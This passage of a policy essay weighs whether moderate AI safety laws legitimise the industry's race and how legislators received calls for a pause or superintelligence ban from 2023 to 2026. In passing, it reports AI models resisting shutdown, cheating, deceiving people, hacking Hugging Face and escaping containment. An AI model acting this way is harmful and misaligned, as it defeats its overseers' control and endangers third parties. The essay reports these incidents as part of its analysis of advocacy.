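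Speakers' actions often give listeners more reason for doubt than their demands do. One commenter replying to Leahy and Alfour could not reconcile Dario Amodei's apparent estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe with Anthropic's decision to take money from Google and Amazon to build more powerful AI. The commenter wrote that such contradictions lead critics to dismiss talk of extinction as a marketing strategy. Leahy seemed more authentic to the commenter because he had consistently opposed building larger systems. An academic who asks for the same reporting law as Anthropic but does not build AI would not face this objection.

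In May 2025, Altman and other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI, which Tech Policy Press described as a notable shift from his earlier support for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that his testimony notably lacked references to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. He may have become less worried, or he may have adapted to a new government and a more commercial company. The change makes a company's warnings harder to trust, though it does not prove that he was insincere in 2023.

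No published study seems to have tested whether audiences discount a warning because it comes with a small demand. There are only anecdotes, and they conflict. Nate Soares has reported from meetings with officials that some of them do discount warnings for this reason. At the 2023 hearing, Altman rejected a pause, and the senators did not appear to think less of his warnings. Blumenthal told him that he obviously cared "deeply and intensely", and Marcus vouched for his sincerity. But senators are often polite to witnesses, and Altman had asked for licensing, which is not a small demand.

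Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment in which they show people the same warning about extinction, followed at random by a request for annual reports, a request for a halt or no request, and then ask how sincere the speaker seemed and how dangerous they think AI is. They would need to vary whether the speaker worked for an AI company, to separate the effect of the demand from the effect of the job. Some participants should also see a speaker who asks for annual reports but says that a halt would be better and explains why they aren't asking for one. If participants found that speaker as credible as the one who demanded a halt, moderate advocates could protect their credibility by being more open, without changing what they ask for.

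## Whether moderate rules legitimise the race

The invented figures in the last section treated a useless reporting law as a waste of a campaign's money. Some critics think such a law does positive harm, because it makes dangerous development look safe. They describe, more or less, five steps:

1. A legislature passes a weak rule, for example that companies must publish safety plans.
2. Companies comply cheaply, because they already do most of what the rule requires.
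3. Companies and politicians present this compliance as proof that the technology is safe.
4. Voters and legislators worry less, so pressure for stronger rules falls.
5. Development continues as before, now with official approval.

If only the first two steps happen, the law is merely useless. The third and fourth make it harmful, but it does more harm than good overall only if that harm outweighs its benefits. On the earlier figures, the law cuts risk by 0.3 percentage points and a halt cuts it by 8, so the law would do more harm than good if it made a later halt more than 3.75 percentage points less likely. Someone who gives a halt only a 2 percent chance cannot think the law does that much damage, since that chance can fall by at most 2 points. The charge should therefore worry people who think a halt, or some other strong rule, is achievable.

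California's SB 53 fits the first two steps fairly well. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would put into law the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Late amendments made compliance cheaper. According to the California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to face the heaviest duties. They also let companies send the state a confidential summary of risk assessments for internally used models instead of making the assessments public. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that, while bargaining with industry in the final weeks, Wiener also agreed to limit which workers the law protects and what they can safely report.

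The later steps of the argument are harder to establish. People who want a halt and critics of corporate power both believe them, but the two groups want different rules in place of moderate ones.

### Critics of corporate power

The AI Now Institute is a research group that wants to limit the power of large technology companies. In June 2025 Congress was still considering the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Amodei had written in the New York Times in favour of regulating the industry, mainly through transparency. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, from the institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), replied that this looked like a reasonable middle ground only because others were asking for no rules. It warned that "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" is as harmful as no regulation.

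One example is facial recognition. In 2019, calls grew to ban its use in sensitive areas such as policing. Several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it, often in their marketing. Washington State eventually passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits and consultation. Many advocates had wanted to ban police use altogether.

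In the example, a company backed a weak rule while others were demanding a ban. It would be stronger evidence if Brennan and colleagues had shown that Washington's legislators would otherwise have passed the ban or lost interest in one afterwards. A company may also support a mild law because it expects the strong one to fail anyway.

Brennan and colleagues call disclosure urgent, but they object to stopping there, and above all to a federal disclosure law that would prevent states from going further. They also want testing before release, which is a moderate demand, along with bans on the worst uses, limits on the use of personal data, and strict antitrust enforcement. Strict antitrust enforcement could hinder a slowdown, since the leading companies may need relief from antitrust law before they can agree on one.

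Law scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Against AI Half Measures*. They define a half measure as one that is not forceful or decisive enough for the risks it addresses, and they discuss four kinds: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, voluntary ethical codes, and giving individuals more control over their data. They write that such measures, used alone, provide "only a veneer of accountability" while harms continue to grow.

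The researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford identified ten limitations of transparency, several of which apply to frontier AI. Seeing a problem does not give anyone the power to fix it, especially if the people responsible do not fear exposure. A company can publish so much that readers miss what matters. The experts who interpret the documents may have interests of their own. Some systems are so complex that even their makers cannot understand them by looking inside.

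Hartzog and colleagues want legislators to ask what they want to see, how seeing it will lead to understanding, and how understanding will lead to change. SB 53 does reasonably well on the first two questions. Outsiders can read a company's safety plan, and a specialist can judge whether it is any good. But if the specialist finds the plan inadequate, California can only make the company follow it. Change would have to come from embarrassment, pressure from customers or investors, or a new law. If the plan reassures people instead, that change may never happen.

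On this view, even a rule with real limits can legitimise a technology. Maryland passed a law regulating how police use facial recognition. Hartzog and colleagues accept that its safeguards may be meaningful, but think the law still had the incidental effect of endorsing police use, when legislators should first have asked whether the technology should exist. This reasoning applies to strong rules as much as weak ones. A licence from a federal agency would endorse an AI model much more clearly than a safety plan on a company's website would, but it would also offer much more protection. The degree to which a rule endorses a technology is therefore not by itself a reason to reject the rule.

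These scholars are not allies of the pause movement. They treat the claim that superintelligence threatens humanity as another version of the story that powerful AI is inevitable, and they sympathise with ethicists who say the claim distracts from present harms. They would see a ban on superintelligence as another half measure if it left face surveillance and data collection alone.

### Soares and the drafters of SB 1047

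Nate Soares makes the charge on behalf of people who want a halt. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), published in June 2025, shortly before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he criticised friends who had helped draft SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules with "teeth". One friend took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed.

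Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the biggest companies. Soares concluded that politicians thought the bill was about an ordinary new industry rather than a threat to everyone's life. He found their reading understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to propose annual reports. He conceded that he and his friend had each interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed, so the events could not settle the argument.

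A commenter whom others in the thread call Buck disagreed. He thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because it would have been easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He could not think of anyone who opposed the bill but would have supported a stronger one, and the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it certainly would not have.

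Soares answered that he had wanted a bill designed around the extinction threat, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. Such a bill, he said, would have described a danger that scientists and industry leaders were warning about. He had no firm view on whether it would have passed. He remembered telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected the memory.

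Soares's most serious accusation was his suspicion that SB 1047 had been "a force holding the Overton window together". He thought anyone following the debate could infer that serious people did not talk about AI killing everyone, and that yearly safety reports would deal with the problem fairly well. He considered both ideas false and harmful. He judged the bill's overall effect on the conversation to be between neutral and quite bad. He also thought it might have helped turn Cruz and Vance against regulation and hardened the opposition of Democrats such as Governor Gavin Newsom and Nancy Pelosi.

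They also disagreed about why officials had become more willing to discuss extinction. Buck attributed the change almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares thought that was only part of the reason. He had found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and he gave much of the credit to people who had spoken bluntly to members of Congress and shown them models cheating or resisting shutdown. Buck ended up agreeing with many of Soares's points, but not all. He still thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from everything he would want. Another commenter went further than Soares, arguing that the bill should have gone ahead only in a stronger and clearer form. Because the commenter thought this was politically impossible, they would have preferred to drop the bill.

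Buck has the better argument about votes, and Soares does not really contest it. Soares's evidence about the conversation suggests that the debate over SB 1047 may have polarised people, not that it made them complacent, which is the harm he describes. If the bill had persuaded politicians that annual reports were enough, they should have been content with annual reports, but Cruz and Vance thought even modest regulation was too much. Soares also undersells the bill. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Because the governor vetoed it, no company could claim to be safe by complying with it, so SB 1047 provides no evidence about whether companies would use moderate rules in that way.

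### A floor under competition

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, thinks minimum standards weaken the race. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, published in late 2025 while the act awaited the governor's signature, he describes two companies. Company A tests a model for six months. Company B tests for three, releases first and takes some of A's customers. A then cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then one. Neither company wants to cause harm, but the more careful one loses customers. A legal minimum would remove B's advantage because B could no longer cut its testing short.

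Bores cites New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017 and in 2019 extended data security rules to any business holding New Yorkers' information. Companies must protect the data and report breaches, and the attorney general can sue those that do not. Bores points out that the attorney general has won cases and settlements under these rules and that Wall Street did not move away.

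The effect on the two companies in the example depends heavily on what the minimum covers. The version of the RAISE Act that Bores described would have forbidden a company to release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. That limits what B can gain by hurrying, though B still chooses the tests. A law that only requires companies to publish a plan and follow it limits B less, because B can publish a plan with three months of testing, follow it and still release first. But the law makes it harder for A to shorten its testing quietly, because A would have to publish a weaker plan and face questions about it. So a publication rule may slow the race to the bottom, even though it sets no minimum for testing.

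If Bores is right, careless companies should do more safety work once the rules exist, and careful ones should feel less pressure to copy them. There is little sign of either so far. Anthropic still blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause, five months after SB 53 became law. Bores and the other sponsors of state safety laws have called for coordinated pacing, which suggests that the laws have not ended the race. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked whether Elon Musk's xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

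An episode from August 2026 fits Bores's account better. OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, until it could add stronger security. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published safety plan, which may have made ignoring the threshold riskier. But OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face a month earlier, which gave the company enough reason to be careful even without a law.

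### How companies have used the rules

The critics predict that companies will cite one set of rules to avoid another. OpenAI did this before SB 53 had passed. In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement.

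Lehane argued that overlapping rules waste effort, that federal bodies can run tests involving national security secrets that a state cannot, and that inconsistent state laws help Chinese competitors. The first two points are sensible. But the code is voluntary, and under Lehane's proposal signing it would have counted as compliance whatever the company did afterwards, leaving California little to enforce. The New Republic described the request as coming after SB 53 became law, but Lehane wrote seven weeks before Newsom signed it. The letter was therefore an unsuccessful attempt to avoid a first state law, rather than a use of SB 53 to resist a second.

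A bill in Illinois came closer to doing what the critics feared. In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, under which a developer with a public safety plan would not be liable for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did over $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that the bill had no way to enforce the requirement for a plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bargain "pretty indefensible", because companies would get almost complete protection in return for very little. A published plan would have given a company legal approval directly, without anyone having to be persuaded that the company was safe.

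The bill also shows how the mechanism can fail, because a weak rule reassures people only if nobody influential points out that it is weak. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. Illinois enacted its audit law, SB 315, three months later.

OpenAI then adopted the state laws as a model. In a May 2026 Politico report reproduced by Encode, Lehane explained a strategy of "reverse federalism", which meant getting large states to pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice. Politico described these as laws "the industry can live with". In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and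 federal action*, called the three laws progress towards a common baseline. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but it was now presenting SB 53 as part of its own plan, much as the facial recognition companies had done. Whether such a baseline stops stronger laws is a separate question from whether it makes people less worried.

### Disclosure and public pressure

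SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, one of the most alarming incidents of the law's first year, so OpenAI had no duty under that law to report it. The company disclosed it voluntarily. The critics can fairly say that the law offered less protection than people may have assumed.

But the disclosure increased pressure for both moderate and maximal demands. On August 3 the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to improve security throughout development. In September Sanders and Casar cited the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in arguing for a ban on superintelligence.

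That does not rule out a soothing effect from the reporting laws, because what alarmed people was news of an attack. A plan published without such news could still soothe people in the way critics describe. No one can observe how much pressure there would have been in 2026 if California had passed nothing. The state's legislators certainly remained interested in AI. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) describes a large group of bills they passed by the end of August. But many of these deal with employment, chatbots and children's safety, so they are weak evidence about support for slowing frontier development.

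OpenAI's request for more regulation in August counts against the simplest version of the charge, in which companies point to their compliance and ask to be left alone, but there are less flattering explanations for the request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, as saying that the extra cost would create a "moat" against smaller competitors if the rules eventually applied to them. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between that and their creating a moat.

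Critics disagree about whether it is bad for rules to shield established AI companies from new competitors. The AI Now Institute considers a market with a few entrenched companies one of the main harms of AI. Someone who mainly fears a race could see fewer competitors as an advantage, because fewer companies would have to agree to slow down.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who worked on SB 53, found OpenAI's description of its past support for the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before release, and that hearing this from OpenAI helped. On his account, a company that endorses a moderate rule can draw attention to the danger as well as reassure people.

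Lehane told the Guardian, as The Next Web reported, that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing. He also said that people should expect persistent attacks from AI systems, and that defending against them would take "really superior models". Most moderate laws don't include a pause mechanism, and a company that wanted the public to stop worrying would be unlikely to request one. But the argument for superior models gives companies a reason to keep racing that becomes more persuasive as the danger grows.

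## How lawmakers have received calls for a pause or ban since 2023

Some moderate advocates warn that officials stop listening to anyone who asks for a halt. Politicians in Washington, London and Brussels have heard such requests since March 2023, and many of their replies are on record. If a politician laughs at a request, that suggests the advocate has lost credibility. A polite refusal is harder to interpret, since officials also turn down people they respect. A politician who accepts that the danger is real but proposes something milder is clearly still listening, though that offers little reassurance to someone who thinks only a halt would work.

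### What the letter and the TIME article asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the important developers, and the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

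The letter also made moderate demands, which people remember less well. The signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A government could adopt much of the letter without imposing a pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME made a purer maximal demand than the letter. He thought the letter understated the "seriousness of the situation", and he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, as quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

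### Official answers in 2023

The White House responded to both in a March 30, 2023 press briefing, archived by The American Presidency Project. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. She replied that the administration had already addressed many of the challenges in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released in October 2022, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. She had nothing to announce and did not mention a pause.

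Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the reporters laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She again cited the comprehensive process and said the White House understood the concerns in the letter. She said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", then thanked him for the drama.

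This exchange is good evidence for the moderates' worry, because the letter got a bureaucratic answer while the TIME article drew laughter within the same few minutes. But Doocy had set up the joke, and Jean-Pierre never called the prediction absurd. The laughter was also much more about the prediction than the moratorium. Someone who predicted everyone's death but asked only for annual reports might also have been laughed at.

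Legislators responded more seriously. Gary Marcus had signed the letter, and less than two months later a Senate subcommittee invited him to testify beside Sam Altman. At that hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he wanted safeguards, but that the rest of the world would not wait and a flat stop would worry him. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act had replied to the letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed with its main message, and they asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a world summit on very powerful AI.

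The British government published a white paper on AI in the same week as the letter and proposed no new law. In November it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The government also founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak nevertheless said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

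Legislators and governments responded to the letter's concern but did not adopt the pause it demanded. Several of their later measures resemble the letter's moderate demands. For example, Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to a proposed rule on reporting large training runs, which is close to the tracking the signatories wanted. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these measures, because the White House blueprint was already five months old when the letter came out, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and GPT-4, released two weeks before the letter, would have attracted attention anyway. The letter's clearest effect was to prompt the European reply. No leading company is known to have paused because of the letter.

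### Soares's private meetings

Nate Soares thinks officials were more open to blunt warnings than their public answers suggested. He found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a later dinner with an elected official, where Soares encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries. They feared that AI would improve itself and wipe everyone out, and thought this could begin in as little as three years.

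The story shows that an advocate can be more timid than the politician they are talking to, but it is an anecdote, and Soares was not free to share all the details. A politician who has dinner with people worried about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most. Some of Soares's critics told him that officials were probably saying what they knew their supporters wanted to hear, and an official can express sympathy at a private dinner without committing to anything. The official had also reached this view before anyone asked for a halt, so the story does not show how an unconvinced politician would respond to that request.

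Soares recalls approaching seven national security professionals as early readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. He also reports that cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and that most elected officials and most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but by June 2025 none of them would do so in public.

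That last detail supports the moderates' case. The politicians who liked the book apparently expected that saying so would hurt them, so they shared the moderates' worry about credibility. They may have been wrong about their voters, but an advocate who needs these politicians' votes has to deal with what they believe.

Soares and some of his friends also disagreed about remarks by two Republicans. On a podcast in January 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk, somewhat dismissively, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Vice President J.D. Vance, after reading AI 2027, a scenario of runaway AI development, was asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to its AI. Some of Soares's friends thought both men's remarks were bad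 signs, but Soares was encouraged that they were discussing the real issue at all. He has a point about Vance, who treated a pause as a serious option with a serious drawback, though he did not come close to supporting one.

### What a hundred British lawmakers signed

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is a better test than private conversations because the lawmakers signed a public statement. In December 2025 the group announced that more than 100 had signed (Friedman 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). The signatories come from both houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

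In the statement they signed, the lawmakers said that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The statement did not include a call for a ban. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, went much further, telling Friedman that countries should prohibit superintelligence and restrict the technologies that lead to it. A lawmaker could sign the statement without agreeing with him, and a member of the governing party who signed would only be asking ministers to do what they had already promised.

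The number of signatories therefore shows that many politicians will publicly associate with a group that talks about extinction. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that the campaign compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons, so the signatories knew what kind of group they were joining. The number is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a request for a ban.

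Parliament's debates that winter show the same split between accepting the danger and accepting the proposed remedy. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety on December 10 thanked two people from PauseAI by name for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record. But Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) also records an MP telling the House that the question was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make AI safe. That MP accepted that the danger was serious, compared AI to a racing car, and warned that Britain would face the kind of lobbying that had killed California's bill.

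In the House of Lords in January, Lord Fairfax spoke openly about extinction and feared that Britain might have only five years to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Later that month, another peer repeated Baroness Harding's argument about the Warnock committee on in vitro fertilisation. The committee had helped set a worldwide standard long before scientists could do everything it covered, and Harding thought superintelligence was at the same stage (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The comparison helps supporters of a ban answer the objection that nobody can regulate something that does not exist yet.

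Ministers responded cautiously but without mockery. In December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that in February a government whip, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. Both pointed to the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks but does not regulate companies.

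### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain put the maximal demand into bills. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on September 3 and released it on September 23. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on September 8. Sobel had previously proposed a narrower amendment that would have let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. Just over ten MPs supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

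ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The British column below follows the group's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The American column combines the sponsors' summary with details from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| | British draft | American bill |
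|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | A system that can seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | A system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Precursors | Skill at cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology; automated AI research; computing power | Includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions |
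| Other advanced AI | Developers must take precautions against improving the listed skills | Development pauses until a new Department of AI has set rules, and releases then need its approval |
| Maximum penalty | Life imprisonment, or for companies a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" for companies |

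The British definition depends on what a system could do to the state, not on how its intelligence compares with a person's. A specialised hacking system could qualify if it could disable the police and the army. The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems choose or shape the direction of the work without a person approving each main stage beforehand. AI could still write code to a plan that a person had approved. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code, such as a responsible scaling policy, would be a defence.

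Casar said the American bill would ban systems with the precursor characteristics as well as superintelligence itself. Taken literally, the ban could cover models already in use, because researchers have caught some of them deceiving people. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could repair some models rather than destroy them. Even so, companies have a much stronger reason to fight a ban that might affect their current products than one limited to future technology.

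### The response in London

Within days of Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a worldwide agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The full group came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat, Scottish National and other parties.

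These lawmakers did endorse a ban. Their number is a little over half of the "over 125 parliamentarians" whom Sobel counted in ControlAI's coalition for binding regulation when arguing for his bill. The comparison is rough, because the two lists may not overlap and the coalition had far longer to grow. Even so, much of the support for the moderate demand seems to have carried over to the maximal one. Many of the best-known signatories took little electoral risk by signing. Butler, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster all sit in the Lords, so they never face voters.

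The government said the bill was not the right approach and was still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. In a speech about sovereignty and security, which the law firm quotes, Sobel called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that Britain needed to take back control. He made a drastic request in language that any defence minister might use, which may have made the bill easier to support.

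The government remained interested in the subject after refusing the ban. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Burnham acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of a threat to the whole species within ten years above 10 percent. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government wanted to lead on regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go. On October 26, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake asked for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement in another Commons debate, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

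In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, most of which match moderate demands such as incident reporting, independent checks and whistleblower protection. One gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. The committee also invited evidence on a global convention on AI safety. The ban bill is unlikely to have discredited the whole subject, since a cross-party committee was recommending so much two months later.

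The committee also noted that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A British ban would therefore stop little by itself, which makes it politically easier for an MP to support. Its main effect would come through the duty to seek an international agreement.

### The response in Washington

An American ban would apply to most of the companies in the race, so supporting it is a bigger commitment, but several of their employees supported it. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out either wonderful or disastrous and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

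The bill's most likely supporters in Congress are progressive Democrats. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, whose members see the ban as a priority for Congress and for the party's possible presidential candidates, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Fortune thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans still controlled and that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Casar said some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

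Other politicians and advocates agreed that AI was dangerous but asked for weaker measures. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

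The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, would not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between President Trump and President Xi to end the "reckless competition". That was also an ambitious demand, so his disagreement with the bill seems to have been more about the means than the size of the danger. His respectful criticism is also some evidence that the bill's sponsors had kept their credibility with a more cautious group.

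President Trump was a much bigger obstacle to an international ban. At the United Nations that week he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. He said the United States was winning the AI race and that whoever won superintelligence "wins". He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, which would make a ban on superintelligence harder to explain.

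Trump opposed a ban, but according to Fortune he had also resisted calls for more government oversight from Amodei, Altman and Musk, none of whom wanted a ban. His opposition therefore does not show that demanding a ban was a tactical mistake, and it gives advocates little reason to prefer either the moderate or the maximal demand, at least when dealing with him. He has accepted voluntary commitments from the companies, but these commit them to less than most moderate laws would require.

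### Why the reception changed

In 2023, people in the White House press room laughed at a forecast of extinction from AI. By 2026, a British prime minister was answering questions about such a forecast, and legislators in both the United States and Britain had proposed bans. Advocacy could explain the change, but so could AI incidents, more capable models and AI companies' own warnings.

The timing in Britain suggests that advocacy persuaded lawmakers. ControlAI had the support of a hundred lawmakers before the containment failures of summer 2026, so those incidents cannot explain it. ControlAI also wrote the bill that Sobel introduced, and he could hardly have introduced one so quickly without outside help. But the hundred lawmakers had signed a call for regulation, not a ban. The letter supporting a ban came in September, after the incidents, which may have persuaded some people to go further.

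In the United States, the incidents were central to the case for a pause or ban. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the summer's containment failures at length in its announcement and added that people had used AI to create new viruses. The British committee also wrote that recent incidents had damaged public trust.

More capable models made such incidents possible, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Models also alarmed people even when there was no accident. OpenAI released Astra on the day the American bill was announced, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area, according to Axios. Casar argued that only four years had passed between the first ChatGPT and models too powerful to control properly.

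Company leaders' statements probably influenced lawmakers more than campaigners in either country could have alone. Sanders based his argument on them, saying that if the leaders admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them continue. His office also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. The companies had offered the promises as an alternative to harsher rules, and Sanders used them to argue for a ban. The source of an estimate also matters. Doocy was quoting an outside critic in 2023, whereas Burnham was asked about an estimate from inside a leading AI company. The newer estimate was also far less extreme, so the difference in source cannot fully explain the change in tone.

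A friend who helped draft SB 1047 told Soares that the endorsements of his book were surprising and suggested politicians were more open than expected. But bluntness that worked in 2025 might still have failed in 2023, when models were weaker and fewer prominent people had spoken up. Similarly, the bills of 2026 show that politicians can now propose a ban and still be taken seriously, but someone who avoided the subject three years earlier may have judged that moment correctly.

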